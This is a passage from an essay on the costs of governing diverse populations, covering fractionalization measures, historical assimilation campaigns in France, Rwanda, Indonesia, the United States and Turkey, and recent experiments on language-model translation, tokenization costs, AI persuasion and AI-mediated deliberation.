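| Ten languages, 10% each, one of them A | 0.90 | 90% |

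The first two countries have the same fractionalization, but the policy fits nine times as many people badly in the second. The policy fits equally few people well in the second and fourth, although their fractionalization is very different. Pakistan's linguistic fractionalization in 1948 would have been the same if the government had chosen Bengali. A measure of how much people differ from their government is closer to what the theory describes, which is one reason Suesse's data on Soviet provinces that differed from the center are useful.

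Fractionalization also treats all differences between groups as equally large. Two groups with nearly identical languages count as much as two that cannot understand each other. Spolaore mentions measures of linguistic, religious and genetic distance as an improvement.

People in the same group may also disagree. Suppose a country has 100 people, 50 from each of two ethnic groups, and half the population wants religious courts while half wants secular ones. Both ethnic groups might be evenly divided on the question, or everyone in one group might want religious courts and everyone in the other secular ones. Fractionalization is 0.5 in both cases, and 50 people get courts they don't want whichever kind the government chooses.

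The two versions could still have very different politics. If both groups are divided, giving each its own state would leave the same argument going on in both, and an ethnic leader who took one side would offend half of his own followers. If opinions split along ethnic lines, the 50 people who lose already share a language and perhaps a territory, and a state of their own would give them what they want. Consistent with this reasoning, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg found in 2017 that ethnicity predicts conflict mainly where it coincides with differences in culture.

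Fifty people are badly served in both versions, so the subjects' loss is the same if they mind equally. The ruler is probably in more danger in the second, because the people who dislike the policy can organize more easily. A researcher who measured heterogeneity cost by civil conflict would therefore record a low cost for the first country, although its people are no happier with their courts.

### Conflict over money and conflict over policy

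Groups can fight over things other than public goods. Two groups can agree about language, religion and the law and still fight over a diamond mine, because any money one group receives from it is unavailable to the other. Such a fight involves no heterogeneity cost. A group may rebel because it dislikes the laws, because officials from another group keep the revenue, or for both reasons.

A ruler can respond to a quarrel over a mine by dividing the proceeds without changing any law, but an equal share of the proceeds may not resolve a quarrel over the law itself. Pakistan had both kinds of quarrel, since the east objected to Urdu and also received less government money.

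Most of the statistics described here do not separate the effects of preference differences from other effects of size and diversity. Krieger and Meierrieks note that a growing population can lead to conflict through scarce resources, disputes over distribution and damage to the environment. All of these could happen in a population that agreed completely about how it should be governed. Research on fractionalization and public services has the same problem. Schools in a diverse country may be poor because people cannot agree on what to teach, or because officials send the money to their own group. Only the first is a disagreement about a public good, since the second would remain even if all parents wanted the same lessons.

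### Whose costs the studies measure

These studies are often cited together as evidence that diversity or size is costly, but they measure costs to different people:

| Evidence | What it measures | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public consumption as a share of output | Services, concessions and security forces together | Taxpayers, and the ruler where spending reduces the surplus |
| Overheads of English local governments | Administrative expense | Local taxpayers |
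| Rule of law in former colonies | Protection against arbitrary government | Subjects |
| Civil wars of divided African groups | Violence and its duration | Subjects and rulers |
| Protests in Soviet provinces | Discontent that people could express | Subjects at first, then the ruler |

Public consumption is the most widely available of these measures and the hardest to interpret. Suppose a government spends an extra 10 million dollars in a province whose people dislike its policy. If the money pays for soldiers, it is a cost of repression to the ruler, and the people may be worse off too. If it pays for schoolbooks in the local language, it is an administrative expense that reduces the people's loss. Public consumption rises by the same amount in both cases. So even if Krieger and Meierrieks are right that population has a positive effect on spending, we can't infer from this whether people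 in larger countries are worse governed.

Evidence on the ruler's losses comes mainly from data on conflict and protest, which might miss the worst-served population because it is too weak to do either. The subjects' loss is the hardest to find. None of these studies measures what payment would make up for living under a policy people dislike. Datta's villager with the unreadable deed would appear in the conflict data only if he took up arms.

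## Attempts to make populations more alike

Governments have often spent decades making their populations more alike before researchers measure how diverse those populations are. Nearly everyone in France now speaks French, its one official language. At the time of the Revolution of 1789, French was one of more than 46 languages and dialects in the country, and most people did not speak it.

### France and Italy around 1860

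In 1860, French was still a foreign language to about half of the children in France, according to the historian Eugen Weber. In Italy, which was then unifying, at most 10 percent of people spoke what would become Italian, according to the historian Christopher Duggan. Alesina and Reich quote both figures, which are hard to compare because one covers children and the other the whole population.

Estimates for France at the Revolution illustrate the likely error. In 1794 the revolutionary politician Henri Grégoire estimated that three million of 29 million people, or about 10 percent, could speak French. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later wrote that 12 to 13 percent spoke it "correctly". Fewer people should meet this stricter definition, but Hobsbawm's figure is higher, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Grégoire also had a reason to exaggerate the problem, because he was arguing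 for the abolition of dialects.

Lespoux (2021) stresses that French policy aimed to make the regional languages disappear, rather than to teach French alongside them. Revolutionary leaders planned to do this through schools, but political turmoil stopped them. The first serious attempt was the Guizot Law of 1833. The Ferry Laws of 1881 and 1882 then made schooling free and universal. Many teachers made pupils who spoke a language other than French carry a token of shame, although no law required it. The government also banned religious instruction in Flemish in 1890 and sermons in Breton in 1902.

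Italy relied more on its army and railways. In 1860 only one railway line crossed a border between the old Italian states, and the new government invested heavily in more lines, partly to tie the south to the north. It sent conscripts away from their home regions and mixed men from different parts of the country in the same regiment. Michele Coppino, who wrote the compulsory schooling law of 1877, wanted schools to produce people "devoted to the fatherland and the king", and he wanted the masses to be content with their station in life.

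Weber and the linguist Anthony Lodge date the wide adoption of French to the early twentieth century, about 70 years after Guizot's law and more than a century after the first plans. For Italy, Alesina and Reich describe the methods but give no date by which most people spoke Italian.

The French campaign was expensive. The education ministry multiplied its budget for primary schools by sixty in less than a decade, though it started from very little. Municipalities had to pay for most of the buildings, and many did not want to. Guizot told parliament in 1834 that 21,000 municipalities either felt no need for primary schooling or did not dare do what it required. Trained teachers were also scarce. The number of teacher-training colleges rose from three in 1828 to 72 in 1834, but by 1846 only 17,000 of the country's 40,000 primary teachers had attended one. If the French experience can be extended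 to a dominant AI, one that could teach every child directly might avoid the delay of training teachers, but it would still have to deal with parents who taught their children something else at home.

### French schools and the 500-inhabitant rule

Railways, newspapers and migration, as well as schools, could have spread French after 1833. Blanc and Kubo (2023), in *French*, isolated the effect of schools by using a cutoff in Guizot's law, which required a primary school for boys only in municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants. A village of 510 people should otherwise have been much like a village of 490, so a sudden difference in language at 500 probably comes from the law.

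They measured language with a survey from 1897 to 1901, when Edmond Edmont traveled around France asking people how they pronounced 1,920 words and expressions. Blanc and Kubo took 50 basic words, such as "cat" and "rain", and counted how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the local word into the one used near Paris. They divided this by the length of the longer word. In ordinary spelling, turning the southern *ceu* ("sky") into *ciel* takes two changes to a four-letter word, a distance of 0.5. (They used phonetic spelling, so their own distances differ a little.)

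Just above the threshold, the distance from French was about 0.1 lower, a reduction of roughly 20 percent. The estimates use only 60 to 141 municipalities, and the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. About three quarters of the change was in words and the rest in accent. The total shift toward French was probably larger, because villages below the threshold may have been shifting too. Even so, much of the difference remained after nearly seventy years of state schooling.

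The law brought several changes at once, including a national curriculum, approved textbooks, inspectors and trained teachers. About two thirds of the municipalities near the threshold had offered some education before 1833, so Blanc and Kubo think the curriculum and the teachers mattered most. A 2026 version of the study, Blanc's *The Making of France*, again finds that the schools spread French.

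Municipalities above the threshold were also more likely to be the birthplace of someone who won a medal for resistance during the Second World War, and less likely to be the birthplace of someone who joined the Gestapo or the Waffen-SS. In a 1969 referendum on giving more power to the regions, their yes vote was 2 to 6 percentage points lower. Blanc and Kubo conclude that the proposal, which lost with 52.4 percent against, would have passed without the nation-building campaign. That conclusion is too strong, because adding 2 points, the low end of the estimate, to the 47.6 percent who voted yes would not produce a majority, and the estimate comes from villages in just two regions, Lorraine and Provence. President de Gaulle had also said he would resign if the proposal lost, so some people were voting on whether he should stay in office.

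### Radio in Rwanda and resettlement in Indonesia

Rwandans already shared a language in 1994, when Hutu extremists killed more than 70 percent of the Tutsi minority. The government that then took power set out to replace ethnic identities with a Rwandan one, partly through state radio. Hills block the signal in some villages, so Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, could compare people who could receive Radio Rwanda with people who could not. They ran experiments with 438 people in 52 villages.

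One experiment tested whether people sorted others by ethnicity without being asked to. Participants saw pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each paired with a neutral statement, and later matched the statements to the men from memory. Someone who confuses one Hutu with another more often than with a Tutsi is paying attention to ethnicity. People with radio reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to show this pattern, compared with an average of 86 percent. When choosing partners for a cooperative task, they were about 16 percentage points more likely to pick someone from the other group. In a game about trusting a partner with money, they offered members of the other group 47 percent more.

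Critics of the Rwandan government argue that people only pretend to be reconciled. Blouin and Mukand tested this by having some participants play the trust game in public and others in private. In villages without radio reception, public offers were more than 25 percent higher than private ones, which suggests that people there were exaggerating their trust in public. In villages with reception, public and private offers were about the same.

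This is good evidence that the change was sincere, but it comes from a country where expressing ethnic hostility is dangerous. The authorities can jail people for it under a law against "genocide ideology", and the ruling party has informants in the villages. The law applies with or without radio reception, so the study measures the effect of broadcasts in addition to coercion. It is unclear whether broadcasts would work without coercion. Radio can also make groups more hostile to each other. Broadcasts helped to incite the 1994 killings, and in Croatia, exposure to Serbian radio increased hostility to Serbs.

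In the 1980s, Indonesia's government tried to integrate ethnic groups through contact by moving two million people from different groups into hundreds of new settlements. Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2019) found in *Unity in Diversity?* that settlements with many small groups integrated more. People there were more likely to speak the national language at home, marry outside their ethnic group and give their children names less associated with it. In settlements with a few large groups, people became more attached to their own group and integrated less. Living in separate neighborhoods weakened both effects.

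A made-up example suggests why. In a village with ten groups of equal size, nine out of ten people a settler meets at random belong to another group, so the national language is useful every day. In a village with two groups of equal size, half the people share the settler's language, and the other group is an obvious rival. So the village with ten groups scores higher on fractionalization (0.9, against 0.5), but its people may be easier to make more alike.

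### When pressure strengthened the minority

German-Americans were one of the best assimilated immigrant groups in the United States before the First World War, though many of their children went to schools that taught partly in German. After the United States entered the war against Germany, a mob in Illinois lynched a German immigrant, Iowa's governor called for people to stop speaking foreign languages on trains and over the telephone, and many states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools.

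Ohio and Indiana passed laws specifically against German in 1919, while neighboring Michigan and Kentucky had no language laws. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) followed children of German immigrants from both sides of the border through later census and army records. She compared those of school age at the time with older people from the same state, then compared that gap across states. Two decades later, men affected by the ban were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War. They were also 6 to 9 points more likely to have married within their ethnic group, and they gave their children names that were more German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert.

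The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, gives a difference of only about 1 percentage point for the sons of German immigrants in its summary of the research. The backlash was limited to some families. Children with one German parent reacted less or became more American, so the ban had no clear average effect on assimilation. It mostly widened the gap between strongly and weakly German families.

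Parents seem to have made up for what the schools no longer taught. In a later presentation, Fouka (2023) compares Sunday-school attendance and German-language church services in places with and without the laws, and treats the differences as direct evidence that parents did so. The reaction to the laws was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church ran many of the German schools. It was also stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population, perhaps because parents there could not count on neighbors to pass on the culture.

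Alsace-Lorraine is another example of backlash. Germany annexed most of the region in 1871, France regained it after the First World War, and both states campaigned to assimilate its people. Blanc and Kubo list a 2022 study of the region by Sirus Dehdari and Kai Gehring among those that found a backlash against forced assimilation. Dehdari and Gehring also used the 1969 referendum, the same vote in which support for regional power was lower in places with Guizot's schools. Blanc and Kubo leave the annexed territory out of their sample, and Edmont's survey covered Romance languages, which include Occitan but not Breton, Basque or Flemish. The evidence that assimilation succeeded in France therefore omits some of the places where one would most expect resistance.

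Schooling has disappointed governments elsewhere too. In Kenya, Willa Friedman and colleagues found that more education under a nationalist curriculum left girls politically alienated and, if anything, strengthened tribal identities. Schools can also make people within a region more alike while making the country as a whole more divided. In Spain, the dictator Francisco Franco had wanted "a single language, Castilian". After his rule ended, schools in Catalonia taught in Catalan again, and their pupils identified more with Catalan independence and voted more for Catalanist parties.

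### What separates success from backlash

Coercion alone does not explain the difference. French teachers shamed their pupils most systematically in Brittany and the Occitan-speaking south, yet Guizot's schools changed language more in the south than in the north. Harsh laws also backed Rwanda's campaign. But French parents could keep their children out of school until the 1880s, and those who sent them got something in return. The American laws mostly took something away, and they applied even to private schools that parents had chosen and paid for.

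Before the First World War, public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis taught in German for half the day. School officials supported this because it drew children out of private German schools, so allowing German may have done more to assimilate these children than the later ban did.

Material benefit fits the evidence better. Guizot's schools had a larger effect where pupil numbers grew fastest and where there were more steam engines, a sign that education paid. These comparisons divide an already small sample, so they are only suggestive. In the United States, English was already worth learning. SIOE describes another study that found immigrant children were becoming American quickly without English-only laws, so the laws had little left to achieve. There is weak evidence that the backlash cost people money, since children of two German parents earned less as adults if they had been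 exposed to the ban, although their schooling had not suffered.

State schooling also seems to have more effect where people accept the state. Guizot's schools had more effect where most priests had sworn loyalty to the secular state during the Revolution. In Morbihan, a part of Brittany where most priests had refused, the clergy did not want children to learn French because it would expose them to irreligious books and company.

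There is little evidence on how age affects the results. The French and American policies both targeted schoolchildren and had opposite results, while in Rwanda the radio seems to have changed people well past school age. None of these studies compares the same policy at different ages.

Fouka also observed people sooner, about 25 years after the bans, whereas Blanc and Kubo measured language after nearly 70 years and votes after more than 130. There may have been a backlash in Occitan villages in the 1850s too, but there is no survey from that time to check.

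### Expulsion and killing

Governments have also made populations more alike by removing people who differed. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed expelling minorities among the steps by which almost all European governments homogenized their populations. Alesina and Reich's category of "odious" homogenization includes extermination.

For most of its history, the Ottoman Empire let religious minorities run their own courts and schools. As it lost territory, its rulers tried to make the population more alike. They expelled 150,000 Greeks in 1914. In the Armenian genocide of 1915 and 1916, they drove the Armenians of Anatolia toward the Syrian desert. Massacres and death marches killed an estimated 800,000 people, though some estimates are higher.

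Non-Muslims made up 19 percent of the population in 1914 and 2.5 percent after the founding of the Turkish Republic in 1923. (Alesina and Reich write "Muslim" here, evidently by mistake.) Migration and the loss of territory account for part of the fall. If we count Muslims and non-Muslims as two groups, religious fractionalization dropped from 0.31 to 0.05. A researcher who saw only this index would conclude that the country had become more cohesive, and a calculation of average heterogeneity cost would leave out the people who had died or been expelled.

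Even after this, roughly 30 percent of the new republic's people were not Turkish, and the state forced Turkish language and identity on them.

### Language, loyalty and preferences over policy

Suppose that Datta's villager in East Bengal had learned Urdu at school. He could then have read his deed, which would have removed one of his losses, but he might still have wanted Bengali as an official language. He might also have become a proud Pakistani and still have wanted a different inheritance law. Language, loyalty and preferences over policy can each change without the others, and most studies measure only one or two of them:

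| Case | Language | Identity and loyalty | Preferences over policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guizot's schools | Closer to French | More Resistance medals, fewer Nazi collaborators | 2 to 6 points less support for regional power |
| Rwandan radio | Already shared | Less attention to ethnicity, more trust | Not among the main outcomes |
| Indonesian settlements with many small groups | More use of the national language at home | More marriage between groups | Not among the reported outcomes |
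| German bans in Ohio and Indiana | German teaching never recovered | Fewer army volunteers, more marriage within the group | Not among the main outcomes |

Only the French study includes a vote on how the country should be governed, and it cannot separate the effect of speaking French from that of patriotic history lessons. Fouka cites research by Davide Cantoni and colleagues in China, where a new school curriculum measurably changed students' political attitudes. This shift in attitudes is closer to a change in what people want from government, and it did not require a new language. Rwanda is the clearest example that people who share a language may still disagree.

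These changes also affect different costs. A shared language reduces the subjects' loss, while greater loyalty mainly helps the ruler, since a patriot may put up with a law he dislikes. Changing people's preferences can lower both costs, but whether indoctrination makes them better off depends on whether one judges by their old preferences or their new ones.

People may be able to cooperate without changing what they want. Blouin and Mukand cite work by the economist Edward Miguel on Tanzania, whose government promoted a national identity. Ethnically diverse communities there raised more money for local public goods than similar communities across the border in Kenya. Nation-building may not be the whole reason, since the two countries differ in other ways, but the Tanzanian communities were still diverse when they raised the money.

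## Experiments on tailoring and convergence with current AI systems

A government could use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to communicate with each person separately in the language that person prefers. Schools and radio stations give everybody the same lesson, usually in one language. The government could use this ability to serve people's existing preferences or to change what they think. Researchers have tested parts of both uses, though the persuasion experiments mostly lasted a few minutes and involved British or American volunteers.

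### Performance in different languages

Datta's villager needed someone to read him a deed written in a language he did not know. A current model could probably translate it into Bengali within seconds. How well current models serve speakers of smaller languages depends on the model and the task.

The best models do almost as well in other languages as in English when questions have a definite answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tests four leading models from 2025 on 433 engineering questions, each asked in both Persian and English. Grok 4 scored 2.5 percentage points higher in English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian, and the gaps for the other two models fell in between. Across all four models, language made no statistically significant difference.

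Smaller models lose much more accuracy when the language changes. On a math test, *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports a cross-language gap of 0.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but 13 percent and 25 percent for two of Google's small Gemma models. *HealMed* (2026) reports a similar split on medical questions. Proprietary models answered 79 to 84 percent correctly in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open-source or specialized medical model exceeded 60 percent. The best non-proprietary model overall, a version of Qwen3, scored 21.7 points lower in those three languages than in six with more training text.

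Exam questions require little writing, so they may make models look better than they are. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model translates a text into another language and back. Leading open-source models scored above 88 in well-resourced languages but below 50 in less-resourced ones, a level at which the translation is unusable. The study also found that scores on the usual multilingual tests poorly predicted which models people preferred.

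Translation into less-resourced languages has improved since 2025, though unevenly. These are some of the scores in *M-GATE* (2026) on difficult texts:

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 (high setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya (Ethiopia) | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Dzongkha (Bhutan) | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Quechua (Andes) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Kinyarwanda (Rwanda) | 0.68 | 0.67 |
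| Average of all ten languages listed | 0.66 | 0.74 |

So the gap has nearly closed for the best models on exam questions, and it seems to be narrowing in translation, where languages with low scores gained the most. But *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave models the same content and question in different languages and found that answers were still measurably worse in 16 less-resourced languages than in Portuguese, although human raters often disagreed about how good a particular answer was.

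All of these tests measure whether an answer or a translation is correct. If a model explains an inheritance law perfectly in Quechua, people don't have to read it in Spanish, but they may dislike the law just as much as before.

### The cost of the same text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge for each one. The tokenizer, which splits the text, usually produces fewer tokens for English than for other languages. Researchers measure this difference with the token premium, which is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English version. At a premium of 2, the same content costs twice as much and takes up twice as much of the limited text a model can process at once.

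Measuring this requires texts that mean the same thing in every language, so *Inherited Weights* (2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The choice of translation still matters a little. Two Brazilian Portuguese versions gave premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. That is history, but *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) and *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) show that speakers of most languages still pay more than speakers of English:

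| Language | Tokenizer | Tokens for each English token |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Qwen2.5 and Mistral (open models) | about 4.5 |
| Bengali | GPT-4o | 1.56 |
| French | Seven current tokenizers | 1.31 to 1.58 |
| Chinese | The same seven | 0.95 to 1.40 |
| Median language | The same seven | 1.69 to 2.15 |

Text in the regional languages that French schools tried to eliminate uses more tokens than the same text in French. *The Invisible Language Tax* reports about 20 percent more for Occitan, 45 percent more for Breton, and 130 percent more for Tahitian.

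Script explains part of the difference. Among languages with few speakers, those written in Latin letters usually take fewer tokens to process than those in other scripts. Tamasheq, a Saharan language, takes far fewer tokens when written in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script. A government that paid by the token would save money if Tamasheq speakers switched to Latin letters, which gives it a small financial motive for homogenization. But script is not the whole reason, because Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, has the highest premium of the languages that *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* covers for GPT-4o.

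The premium for a language can fall without the service becoming cheaper. Anthropic's newest tokenizer lowered the premium for French from about 1.57 to 1.45, but it also splits text in every language into smaller pieces. One set of documents in French came to 122,000 tokens with this tokenizer and 71,000 with Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral. Whether a French reader pays more with Anthropic than with Mistral depends on what each company charges per token.

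Even with a premium of 2, a government would pay the extra cost only when somebody used the service, unlike the cost of bilingual judges and clerks. Suppose it costs 1 dollar a year to answer one person's questions in English and 2 dollars in another language. If 1,000,000 people use English and 100,000 use the other language, the government pays 1.2 million dollars instead of 1.1 million, or about 9 percent more. Collecting texts and training the model in each language is still a fixed cost, but after that a small group adds little to the total.

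### Personalized and general messages

A ruler can also tailor messages while keeping one policy for everyone. In experiments, this has usually made little difference, despite the intuitive fear that AI would make it very effective by using a person's age, party and worries to choose the argument most likely to work on them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest test. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

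The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. Some models received the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it. Others had also trained on conversations labeled with nine further facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. In the third version, the model wrote several possible replies, and a second model used all this information to pick the one most likely to persuade that participant.

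Together, the personalization methods added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 2.3 points more than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

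Two earlier studies with GPT-4 found no clear benefit from tailoring. In Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages tailored to the reader shifted opinions by 4.8 points and general messages by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024 with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views. The experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point difference between tailored and general messages, but found none.

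The best-known result on the other side has weakened. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, education and similar details. With this information, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents, and the study originally reported that it was also more persuasive than GPT-4 without the information. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew the second claim because of a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 49 percent, with a plausible range from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase. The experiment was too small to tell whether personalization helps a great deal or not at all.

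Matching messages to personality has a better record. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages matched to psychological traits were effective across seven small studies of advertising, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political ads matched to readers' personalities in four studies and also found an advantage. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage persisted when pop-ups warned people that an ad was targeting them.

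Tailoring a message to the wrong kind of person may be worse than not tailoring it at all. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed about 1,300 Americans short charity appeals in two experiments. Accurate personalization helped in one, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse in the other. Participants had only a 10-cent bonus to give away.

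These results are hard to combine, partly because few studies test personalization directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one explicit test among the studies it reviewed. Personalization most likely gives a small advantage that depends on which traits the message uses. Conversation may be a more important form of tailoring, because the model responds to what the person has just said. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But a conversation also contains more information than a short message, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to the person.

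### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

If a profile of the listener adds so little, most of AI's persuasive power must come from something else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026 under a slightly different title, compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On the same 100-point scale, people shifted opinions by the following amounts compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

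| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had weeks to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

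The AI's main advantage was probably volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

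AI could also persuade people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a 1-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions wears off. A month after the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on new donations.

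These conversations lasted about 14 minutes, whereas French and Rwandan governments tried to influence people for years. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, or they might stop working as people tire of them. The researchers leave this question for future work. They also note that the participants were volunteers and did not know the people trying to persuade them. Participants could end the conversation after the second exchange.

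Similar doubts apply to an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 American presidential election, in which about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign could have a different effect. One of the journal's reviewers adds in the *Peer Review File* that someone who agrees to spend several minutes with a chatbot may already be more open to new arguments than most voters.

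A government's chatbot might also face more suspicion than a researcher's. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of common misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. People who distrust their ruler might likewise be less persuaded by its chatbot.

The larger problem is that the experiments measure agreement with statements, which is different from obedience to laws. A person who moves from 40 to 50 on a scale about immigration has given up nothing and can move back the next day. The experiments do not test whether people would pay a tax, give up a language or inform on a neighbor because a chatbot told them to, or how they would react to a ruler they could not leave. Such a ruler could repeat its message every day and keep others from answering, which might make persuasion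 more effective. But people who cannot escape a message may come to resent it, as many German-American families seem to have done when states banned German from their schools.

### Persuasion without convergence

Persuading people also doesn't necessarily make them more alike. Suppose one person's support for a law is 30 and another's is 70. If an AI raises both by 10 points, the law becomes more popular, so its critics bear a smaller loss, but the two people still differ by 40 points. People converge only if those further from the ruler's position move more than those closer to it.

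There is some evidence that they do. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed fairly strongly and 3.7 points among those who mostly agreed, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

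An AI can also bring people together by arguing with both sides. In the two American experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 argued against whatever position each participant already held, and the average participant moved 2.5 to 4 points toward the other side. But this usually did not make participants more willing to see their opponents' views as reasonable. In an older experiment, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) gave people in heated online conversations an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase their messages. Both sides became more willing to let their opponents speak, but their policy positions did not change. This second result may be more useful to a ruler who mainly fears conflict, even though the policy suits people no better than before.

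Debate can also increase disagreement. Salvi and colleagues assigned each participant a side at random, and most of the debates left people more convinced of their assigned side. The exception was debates against GPT-4 when it had personal information about the participant. The effect of conversation with an AI on disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the AI argues, mediates or makes people defend a position.

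### Writing that becomes more alike

AI may also affect people who only want help with an email or an essay. The evidence is strongest for effects on how they write. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without help from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Different people's essays were more alike, in both words and ideas, when they were written with the model.

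*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several studies. In one, ideas from an AI model improved individual short stories but made the stories more similar to each other. Another analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing simpler and more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

That last result matters for heterogeneity cost. Two people could use the same chatbot to polish letters to their government, one asking for religious courts and the other for secular ones. Their letters would sound alike, but no single court system would suit them both.

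Other evidence suggests that the content can change too. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who let a model write most of an essay took a different position from the one they might otherwise have taken. Even when it only edited human writing, the model made changes throughout. But an essay is weak evidence of its author's beliefs, because someone in a hurry may leave in the model's argument without believing it. To show that opinions converge, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask for their views without AI help.

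The effect may also depend on how many systems people use. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that one general assistant may pull many writers toward the same ideas, while several specialized ones may expose them to a wider range. The experiment compares both arrangements against writing without AI. If this reasoning is right, a population that relied on one model would come to write more alike than one that used many.

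### Predicting what different groups want

Preference-based transfers are rare partly because governments cannot observe people's losses. An AI that could predict preferences from people's age, religion or home district would make this less of an obstacle.

Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine language models on the political opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States. No model accurately reproduced how opinion was divided within the groups, even when told to answer as a member of the group. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is only a starting point for judging current ones.

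One suspected cause is that training a model to give answers people like can reduce a group to its most common opinion. If 60 percent of a district want religious courts and 40 percent want secular ones, a model may answer "religious" every time, and a government that relied on it would wrongly think the whole district was content. Since heterogeneity cost depends on these differences, a good prediction of the average can be a bad guide to the cost. Giving the correct share would be better, but the government would still not know which 40 percent to compensate.

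### Statements that divided groups accept

The alternative is to ask people what they want and use AI to look for agreement. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions on a question, and one model drafts statements that the group might support. A second model predicts how strongly participants would endorse each draft. The participants then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it.

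*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study involved 5,734 British residents, whose views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a clear but modest advantage. The revised statements also incorporated criticisms from the minority instead of just repeating the majority view.

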